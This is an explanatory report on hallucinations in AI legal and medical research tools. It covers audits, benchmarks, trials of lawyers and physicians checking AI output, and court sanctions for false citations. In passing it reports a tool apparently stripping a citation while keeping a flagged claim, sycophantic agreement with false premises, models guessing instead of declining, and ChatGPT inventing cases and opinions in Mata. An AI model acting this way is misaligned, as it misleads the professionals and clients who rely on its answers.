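Under the equity clean-up doctrine, a court of equity that has jurisdiction over the equitable part of a dispute may decide the legal issues too. Westlaw's tool stated this rule correctly and cited a source. It then added, without a citation, an exception for cases in which the facts supporting that jurisdiction are not established. The researchers found the exception's wording in a search result listed below the answer. It came from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue.

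The researchers suspect that the tool withheld citations to cases with a red flag in KeyCite, which would explain why the source appeared in the search results but not beside the claim. This remains a hypothesis, since a model can leave out a citation for other reasons and only Thomson Reuters knows how the product worked. If the researchers are right, the tool responded to a warning that the claim was unsafe by removing the citation and leaving the claim in place.

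### Which causes mattered most

Magesh and colleagues assigned one or more contributing causes to each hallucinated answer. The table shows how often each cause appeared. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken premise.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
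| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The columns add up to 119%, 104% and 120% because a wrong answer can have several causes. For example, if a search returns a case from the wrong state, the error can count as both poor retrieval and inapplicable authority.

The figures in the table are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many of these as each of the other two. Per 100 questions, poor retrieval contributed to about eight hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and seven from Westlaw. Inapplicable authority contributed to about six from Lexis+ AI and eight from Westlaw. Reasoning errors differed most, contributing to about five from Lexis+ AI and 20 from Westlaw. Westlaw's search therefore failed nearly as often as that of Lexis+ AI, though the table might suggest it failed much less often, and its tool made many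 more mistakes with what it found.

Westlaw's longer answers would explain an increase in reasoning errors from five to about eight, but not to 20. The percentages are based on only about 34 wrong answers from Lexis+ AI and 67 from Westlaw, but the gap in reasoning errors is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2024, LexisNexis would have benefited most from better search, while Thomson Reuters mainly needed a model that interpreted sources more accurately.

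The table probably understates Ask Practical Law AI's retrieval problems, because the researchers assigned causes only to hallucinations and most of that tool's answers were incomplete.

### Changing the search and the model separately

Outsiders cannot swap the parts of a commercial tool, but they can build their own systems. In August 2026 Das and colleagues published hallucination rates for eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The search methods were BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which compares embeddings. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

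The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, followed in brackets by the average percentage of claims that were hallucinated.

| Model | GDPR, keywords | GDPR, embeddings | Civil code, keywords | Civil code, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 (4.6) | 48.3 (9.5) | 45.8 (17.9) | 32.1 (11.2) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 (3.4) | 21.5 (4.7) | 41.1 (16.4) | 13.7 (4.7) |
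| GPT-4o | 30.9 (2.9) | 20.1 (3.0) | 15.5 (4.1) | 9.5 (3.3) |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 (1.5) | 36.2 (5.6) | 8.3 (1.2) | 22.0 (4.9) |

A claim counts as hallucinated here if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. This definition is narrower than the Stanford audit's because it excludes false claims that accurately repeat an inapplicable passage.

GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, although two other systems had the same share of flawed answers on the GDPR. Most flawed answers contained only one unsupported claim. On the civil code, 14 of the 168 answers from GPT-5 with keyword search contained at least one unsupported claim, and 11 of those contained just one.

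On the GDPR, GPT-5's answer-level rate fell from 36.2% to 20.1% when the search used keywords instead of embeddings. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report a likely reason in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*. Keyword search retrieved support for 82% to 86% of the claims in the GDPR reference answers, compared with about 66% for embeddings. Exact wording matters in law, as the moral turpitude error also suggests.

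GPT-4o's answer-level rate moved in the opposite direction, but mostly because its answers were longer with keyword search. It made about 13 or 14 claims per answer with keyword search and seven with embedding search, and the rate per claim was almost the same.

Replacing Llama with GPT-4o also reduced the answer-level rate, from 32.1% to 9.5% with embedding search on the civil code. The drop from Llama to GPT-5 with keyword search was larger, but something besides the model probably changed. The benchmark paper reports that keyword search found support for 65% of the needed claims when paired with Llama and 91% when paired with GPT-5, yet the same search should return the same passages whichever model reads them.

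The ranking also changed on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. GPT-4o with embedding search did best, with hallucinations in 4.2% of GDPR answers and 8.5% of civil code answers. GPT-5 with keyword search, which had ranked first earlier, had rates of 22.5% and 33.8%. Both the search method and the model affect the error rate, but the study gives little reason to prefer one combination in all settings.

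Das and colleagues also conclude that models go wrong mainly by misinterpreting relevant passages, not by using irrelevant ones. With GPT-5 and keyword search on the GDPR, 47.5% of claims came from a relevant passage but did not match the reference answer, while only 1.4% came from an irrelevant one. But the scoring counts any claim missing from the reference answer as incorrect. GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer, so many of the unmatched claims were probably true details that the shorter reference answer left out.

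When tested on claims that an expert had already labelled, the automatic checker also missed most outright contradictions, catching one of seven about the GDPR and eight of 24 about the civil code. The study's separate rates for contradicted claims are therefore unreliable.

### Superseded guidelines and retracted papers

Clinical guidelines, like case law, go out of date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 79.7% of the time without search. One set of search tools raised this to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%.

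In one case, the tool found the right guideline, but the model still gave a wrong answer. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicting documents that a web search had added. Their explanation is plausible, but one case isn't enough to establish it.

*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) offers only weak evidence that contradictory sources make answers worse. The researchers gave five small open models different sets of medical abstracts about medicines and compared the answers with official leaflets. Answers based on the most contradictory abstracts shared 4% to 20% less wording with the leaflets than answers based on the most relevant abstracts, but only 2% to 6% less than answers based on the least contradictory ones. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from using less relevant abstracts. Shared wording is also a poor measure of accuracy.

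A current guideline can also be wrong for a particular patient. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes how advice written for a single disease can harm a patient who has several. A legal tool would make a similar mistake if it applied the ordinary 30-day appeal deadline to a case against a federal agency. A search in December 2026 found no measurement of how often clinical tools apply a guideline that is wrong for the patient.

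Retracted papers are the closest medical equivalent of overruled cases. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary, and asked whether the paper was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 handled all five requests correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. The team tested OpenEvidence separately on the papers it covered, and found that it gave good overviews but was poor at identifying retractions.

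Being good at finding papers can even make this problem worse when the papers have been retracted. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers tested three models with questions written from 93 retracted stem cell articles. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying the article behind a question, and it based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted work.

Models can rarely identify retracted papers from training alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) suggests one reason. About 48% of the retracted health and biology papers checked were in a collection used to train AI models. Nothing in the collection mentioned the retractions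 of 79% of the papers in a sample from all fields.

Removing retracted papers from a tool's collection would not remove everything that relies on them. In another sample from the same study, 53% of retracted papers were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those works may criticise the paper they cite, but others may pass on its findings.

### What stronger models can fix

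Models have become much better at answering factual questions from memory, but some still guess often when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures both with AA-Omniscience, a test in which models have no documents to consult. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

The firm's November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, put that rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The lowest rate on the firm's evaluations page is 4%, for both Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, so a low rate does not require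 a powerful model.

These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that, like Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of questions correctly and guessed on half of the rest would get about 10% of all questions wrong. Progress has been rapid. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in late 2025 only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best scored 13 on a scale from −100 to 100. Fable 5.2 would score at least 58 by the same method even if it guessed on every question it missed, although the firm has since revised the test.

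The test is closed-book, so it provides little evidence of how well a model reads a source. It is most relevant to a grounded tool when the search finds nothing useful. A model that declines to answer then prevents an error, while one that guesses may attach a real citation to its guess. But a willingness to decline won't help much when the search returns an overruled case that seems to answer the question perfectly.

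Stronger models should help most with misreadings, such as reversed holdings and arguments mistaken for rulings. They can also improve the search. A model that recognises that the airline question is about negligence can search for that term, and the newer products let it search again if the first results are poor. Better reading might prevent even the *Arturo D.* error, because the tool cited the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

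Other errors survive because the information needed to catch them is outside the text. A judgment doesn't show that a later case overruled it, and a paper's original text doesn't show that it was retracted. Even a model that interprets the text correctly needs a citator, a version date or a retraction notice to detect that the source is no longer reliable, and it can check these only if the tool gives it access. This information often exists. In the sample described in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, OpenAlex, a public database of research, had flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers.

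The collection must also contain the right law or evidence, because a stronger model cannot reliably supply what is missing from memory. Good metadata helps only if the tool applies it to the claim as well as the citation, and Westlaw's tool may not have done so.

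## Do lawyers and doctors catch the errors?

AI companies and courts count on professionals to check AI answers, but in the experiments so far, people have missed many of the errors. The evidence on doctors is fairly direct, because researchers have deliberately given physicians wrong advice and recorded how the physicians responded. The evidence on lawyers comes from law students and mostly concerns the quality of their finished work.

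### Law students with and without AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of a retrieval-based legal tool. In the trial, 127 students from two US law schools completed six realistic assignments, such as writing a persuasive letter, analysing a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. They worked with Vincent AI (the retrieval-based tool), with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers) or without AI. Both tools were late-2024 versions. The table combines figures from LawNext and the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*.

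| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, on four of the six assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% | – |
| Time saved, on five of the six | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% | – |
| Productivity gain | 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% | – |
| Hallucinations in all finished work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%. Most of the quality improvement came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

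vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertised the hallucination counts as showing that Vincent AI, its product, hallucinates less than people do. The difference between three and four is far too small to show that. Even the gap between three and 11 could be luck. If the two tools were equally likely to leave a hallucination in a student's work, and students used each equally often, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Schwarcz and colleagues' own abstract makes a more modest claim, that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

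The counts also don't show how well the students checked Vincent AI's output, since the tool may have made few errors or the students may have removed many before handing in their work.

Practising lawyers may check more carefully than students because they know their fields better and risk sanctions, but other clients and court deadlines may make them check less. The trial shows that people can work faster with a retrieval-based tool without obviously adding hallucinations. It is weaker evidence about current products, many of which combine retrieval with the kind of reasoning that o1-preview introduced.

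Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues ran a second trial in autumn 2025, with about 100 students and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the tasks. Students had up to 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule from five supplied sources. They then answered six multiple-choice questions and wrote a memo applying the rule to new facts. Half used AI for the summary, and nobody used it for the questions or the memo.

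The researchers expected the AI group to understand the law less well once they took the AI away, but that group wrote better summaries and then better memos. Schwarcz said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the researchers had told these students to read the sources and check Gemini's output against them, as associates should when they use Westlaw or Lexis. The result is encouraging for lawyers who do this, but it doesn't show how many would do it unprompted. The reported results also concern the quality of the memos, not how many of Gemini's errors the students caught.

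At the end, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their memo with Gemini. Weak memos improved, but strong ones tended to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made precise sentences vaguer. That is plausible, but the best memos would probably score somewhat lower the second time anyway, because a very high first mark is partly luck.

### Physicians given wrong advice

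*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references or both. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

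Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That is an average over all six cases, though the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but the course clearly didn't prevent the problem. However, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that trained physicians' performance improved by 7.6 points when they saw accuracy ratings beside advice with planted errors.

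Experience helps doctors somewhat in catching AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

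*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. This matters for tools like OpenEvidence because many OpenEvidence users ask about fields other than their own.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same conclusion alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A tool that searches more than 1,000 clinical guidelines generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw it and 38.8% of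 the time if they didn't. The 17-point difference suggests some deference, but it was not statistically significant.

Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors without the tool had no references, and at least one researcher lists the tool's maker as an affiliation.

### When the wrong answer comes with a source

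The tools' makers argue that linked sources let professionals catch mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that the planted-error trials can't test this, because the physicians saw advice without supporting documents. The team built CORA, a retrieval-based dermatology tool, to test what happens when doctors do see the sources.

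Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered each question on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted, and had to rate whether each passage supported the answer. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer. CORA had generated the wrong answers itself, and the physicians didn't know in advance that some of its answers were wrong.

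The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers the questions that only the doctor or only CORA got right at first.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
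| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the citations looked irrelevant, doctors almost always resisted wrong advice. When a citation seemed to support the wrong advice, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and the doctors often failed to notice the difference. This supports the auditors' worry about misgrounded answers. It also shows that opening the source isn't enough to catch these errors, since these doctors had the passages in front of them and had been told to judge them.

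The figures are rough because they come from only 48 decisions in which the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who was unsure of an answer may have been quicker both to see support in a passage and to switch to CORA's answer, so the citation may not have caused the change. No group saw CORA's answers without citations.

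Deferring to CORA was reasonable, since it answered roughly 87% of the questions correctly. A doctor who copied every answer would have scored slightly higher than the average physician in the study. But a tool can make its users more accurate overall and still cause them to make errors they would have avoided alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

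### How often people open the sources

Members of the public almost never open the sources behind Google's AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. The researchers matched only the first three sources, so they may have missed a few clicks. Most people searching Google also have less at stake than a lawyer writing a brief.

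People seem to do little checking even when asked to assess an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, yet the students clicked on only about 12% of them.

There is much less evidence about professionals, and most of it is self-reported. According to Gizmodo, most of the doctors NBC asked about OpenEvidence's links said they open them only when a result is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors that sound right. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, focus-group participants considered OpenEvidence trustworthy because it provides citations.

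Clinicians who use AI to write medical records report more checking. The 56 regular users surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line. Users with more trust in the output checked less of it. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. Self-reports like these probably overstate how much people check, since few professionals like to admit carelessness.

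Spending longer with an answer doesn't necessarily help people catch errors. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment in which people who saw references spent more time on their first search task, but it found no evidence that they noticed when references were invalid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) is slightly more encouraging. People who checked randomly chosen citations trusted the answer no more than one with no citations. But random citations are easy to reject because they are unrelated to the question, while the errors that matter most in law and medicine usually cite something on the right subject.

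None of these studies recorded how often lawyers or doctors open citations during real work. The tools' makers could probably find out from their usage logs.

### Why checking support takes longer

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that software can look up a PubMed identifier, the number assigned to each paper in the main medical index, in under 10 seconds. It estimates that a person with only an author and year needs about two to five minutes to find the right paper and verify that it supports the claim.

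OpenEvidence cited about 33 references per answer in the test by Lotan and colleagues. At up to 10 seconds each, checking that they all exist would take at most five and a half minutes. Checking by hand that they support the answer, at two to five minutes each, would take between one and nearly three hours. Links make each paper quicker to find, and a doctor needs to check only the claims that would change the treatment. But checking even five references could take 10 to 25 minutes, far longer than most doctors can spend on a question between patients.

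A legal citation can take even longer to check. To catch Lexis+ AI's mistake about *Byrd v. State*, a lawyer had to read far enough to learn that the court had struck the camping law down. Sometimes the lawyer must also judge whether the facts are similar enough for the decision to apply. An assistant with no legal training can confirm that a case exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires the legal judgment that the lawyer hoped to save time on.

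According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to the tool when an answer is harder to verify. Such deference also complicates the claims about productivity, because the time savings in Schwarcz and colleagues' first trial already account for whatever time the students spent checking. If they checked too little, a careful lawyer would save less time.

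### How many errors get through

The share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors users miss. Magesh and colleagues found that 17% of Lexis+ AI's answers to hard questions were flawed in spring 2024. If users caught 80% of those flawed answers, 3.4% of all answers would be flawed and go unnoticed.

The 80% is only an assumption. The table shows how the result changes as this figure varies between the two rates at which the physicians in Chanda's study resisted wrong advice. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

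| Share of flaws caught | Flawed answers that pass, per 1,000 | Chance that at least one passes in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 92.0% (no citation seemed supportive) | 14 | 24% |
| 80.0% | 34 | 50% |
| 50.0% | 85 | 83% |
| 34.8% (a citation seemed supportive) | 111 | 90% |

Citations can therefore offset some of the benefit of retrieval. If retrieval halved the rate of flawed answers from 34% to 17%, but the citations led users to check less carefully and catch 50% of flaws instead of 80%, the share of answers with an uncaught flaw would rise from 6.8% to 8.5%. Halving the error rate leaves users worse off if they become more than twice as likely to miss each remaining error.

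Nobody has shown that citations have this large an effect in practice, and citations also help users confirm right answers. A single catch rate is a simplification because users probably catch most invented cases, fewer misgrounded answers and very few omissions.

### A study of real work

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that separately varies whether an answer is correct and how good its citations are. Right and wrong answers would each appear with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. Assigning these combinations at random would show whether a plausible citation causes people to accept a wrong answer. Lawyers could do the same test with draft memos that never reach a court.

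Measuring how many errors lawyers and doctors miss in practice requires a field study. Researchers could use the errors the tools already make, since planting errors in advice about real patients would be unethical. A law firm or hospital would save every answer, along with a record of which sources the user opened and for how long. Independent experts would later identify the flawed answers and check whether each flaw reached the filed brief or the patient's treatment. They would also need to examine work done without AI to see how many errors professionals make on their own.

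If 17% of answers were flawed, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 170 flawed answers, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within six percentage points. If current tools are wrong only 3% of the time, the same precision would require a sample of nearly 5,700 answers.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a model inside the live records of 16 Kenyan clinics, with independent local physicians reviewing the cases. Clinicians told researchers that they lost confidence in the tool after it gave unsuitable advice, and they then ignored many good recommendations. A field study should therefore count the correct answers that users reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

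## What have courts done about false citations, and has it deterred them?

Courts have fined lawyers for false citations, removed them from cases and reported them to disciplinary bodies. The number of known incidents still rose steeply until early 2026. It now seems to be falling, but better AI models could explain the fall as easily as the penalties could.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, Judge Castel of the federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers and their firm, fining them $5,000 and ordering them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

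Castel attached one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake case's full text into their trusted collections, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within a few days. Both publishers now put warnings on rulings that discuss false citations.

### How many cases there are

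In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database's growth can be traced through snapshots in Willison (2025), Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), material from the software vendor Vaquill, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

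| Date | Decisions in the database | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Law |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

About two thirds of the October total came from the United States, where Charlotin says court records are easier to search.

The legal publishers' warnings provide a rough check on the American figures. In early June 2026, the UNC Law Library found 889 flagged decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, compared with 1,058 in Charlotin's database. The federal totals were close, at 673, 645 and about 720. The state totals varied more, at 216, 152 and about 340, so any single count of state decisions probably misses many.

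*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases: seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in 2026 up to March 10. The decisions identified 211 invented cases, but 54 of them mentioned fake cases without listing them, so the true number is probably higher. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker, which gives him a commercial interest in the problem, though anyone can look up the decisions he counted.

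### Who files them, and with which tools

Most of the people caught with false citations have no lawyer. Self-represented parties account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database and 78% of the Canadian ones. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), listed 100 confirmed or suspected incidents by October, and self-represented parties accounted for 64% of them.

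Still, hundreds of American lawyers have also filed false citations. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 cases involving lawyers, drawn from the database as it stood in October 2025. Half of the firms responsible were solo practices and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief and may not be able to afford the best research services. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed their limited research subscription for their use of ChatGPT. But small firms also make up much of the profession, so these figures don't show that their lawyers are more careless than others.

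Charlotin sorts the errors into invented cases, false quotations, misdescribed cases and outdated law. Invented cases are the best known, but in February 2026 Chief Judge Elrod wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Any database will overrepresent invented cases because they are the easiest to expose.

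Court orders usually don't name the tool responsible. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named one, and some named several. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Claude in five, Copilot in four, Gemini and Lexis's AI tools in three each, and CoCounsel and Perplexity in one each. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reports that those caught had most often used chatbots.

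ChatGPT could have three times as many known cases as Westlaw's tools because three times as many lawyers draft briefs with it, rather than because it is less safe. Lawyers may also check one tool's output more carefully than another's. Calculating an error rate for retrieval-grounded tools would require the number of filings prepared with each tool, which nobody has published.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations among roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". But many of the 40 million probably involved no AI and no legal brief, and the 955 include only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. The ratio mainly shows that a randomly chosen case is unlikely to contain a known hallucination.

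### The *Farris* brief

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026, gives the clearest account of a retrieval-grounded product contributing to a false brief. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case and was appealing a sentence lengthened because of his leadership role. The court had appointed his lawyer because he could not afford one.

The judges' first clue was the name of the file containing the main brief, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three nonexistent quotations, one attributed to the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two real Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so they did not think the lawyer had attributed a real quotation to the wrong case.

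The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court had reversed a sentence increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court did vacate an increase, but only because of a question about how to count the participants in the crime. The brief claimed there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, when he had conceded that he did.

The court ordered the lawyer to explain. He replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked in the same file for six hours. He did the same for the reply brief, which repeated two of the false quotations. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he said this was his first time using it this way for an appeal. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations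 and that he hadn't checked the draft properly.

He spent six hours editing the brief, and looking up three quotations would have taken a small part of that time. He evidently worked on the text without opening the decisions it relied on, or at least without reading them closely. The auditors feared this failure, and Dahn, the Westlaw executive, expected lawyers to avoid it by reading the cases. Every authority was real, so checking only that the authorities existed would have found nothing wrong.

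Citing the Stanford audit, the judges wrote that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can cause errors, even when it comes from a trusted legal provider. They also faulted the lawyer for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work. But they did not examine how CoCounsel had produced the quotations. They described staff uploading documents but did not say whether the tool also searched Westlaw, so the opinion doesn't establish whether retrieval failed or the model generated the quotations without retrieved text.

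The court removed the lawyer from the case, denied him pay for the appeal, and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar and to its own chief judge to consider discipline. It did not fine him. Farris got a new lawyer and a new briefing schedule, which delayed a decision on his sentence. Thomson Reuters was not a party, and the ruling imposed nothing on it.

### Other cases involving tools that search

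In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, a lawyer for the plaintiff used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline. Lawyers at a second firm put its contents into a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. A corrected version still contained errors. The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, said the citations had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to look them up. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. Access to Westlaw's tools didn't prevent invented cases from reaching the court, but *Lacey* doesn't show which of the three tools invented them.

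*Fletcher* is even less clear about which tool was used. Judges on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief. The lawyer first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When asked which ones, she named four free databases along with Casetext, which became CoCounsel, and vLex. The judges checked the case summaries in the free databases and found none of the false quotations. They concluded that she had used AI for most or all of the brief, but never established whether it was one of the legal products. A database entry that named CoCounsel or vLex would rest only on the lawyer's evasive account.

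General search engines can also lead to false citations. In November 2026, two High Court judges in England criticised a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a nonexistent precedent. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the reference apparently came from an AI response to an internet search.

Judges have made these mistakes too. Bloomberg Law reports that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticized two federal judges over faulty rulings, which both had withdrawn in 2025. In New Jersey an intern had used ChatGPT, and in Mississippi a law clerk had used Perplexity, a search tool that writes answers with links to web pages. No opposing lawyer reviews a judge's draft before publication, so an error can take effect before anyone challenges it.

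### How the penalties compare

The table lists *Mata* with four federal decisions from 2026. LawNext describes the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. The prosecutor's case is *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the Eastern District of North Carolina.

| Case | What the lawyers filed | Response when caught | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, June 2023 | At least six invented cases | Stood by them | $5,000 fine, letters to client and judges |
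| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | 16 false quotations, five other misstatements | Evasive | $2,500 fine |
| *Whiting*, March 2026 | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements | Refused to answer | $15,000 fine for each of two lawyers, opponents' legal fees, double costs |
| *Farris*, April 2026 | Three false quotations, two misdescribed cases | Admitted it promptly | No pay, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
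| *Fivehouse*, May 2026 | False quotations and descriptions of three real cases | Admitted AI use only under questioning | Public reprimand, after losing his job |

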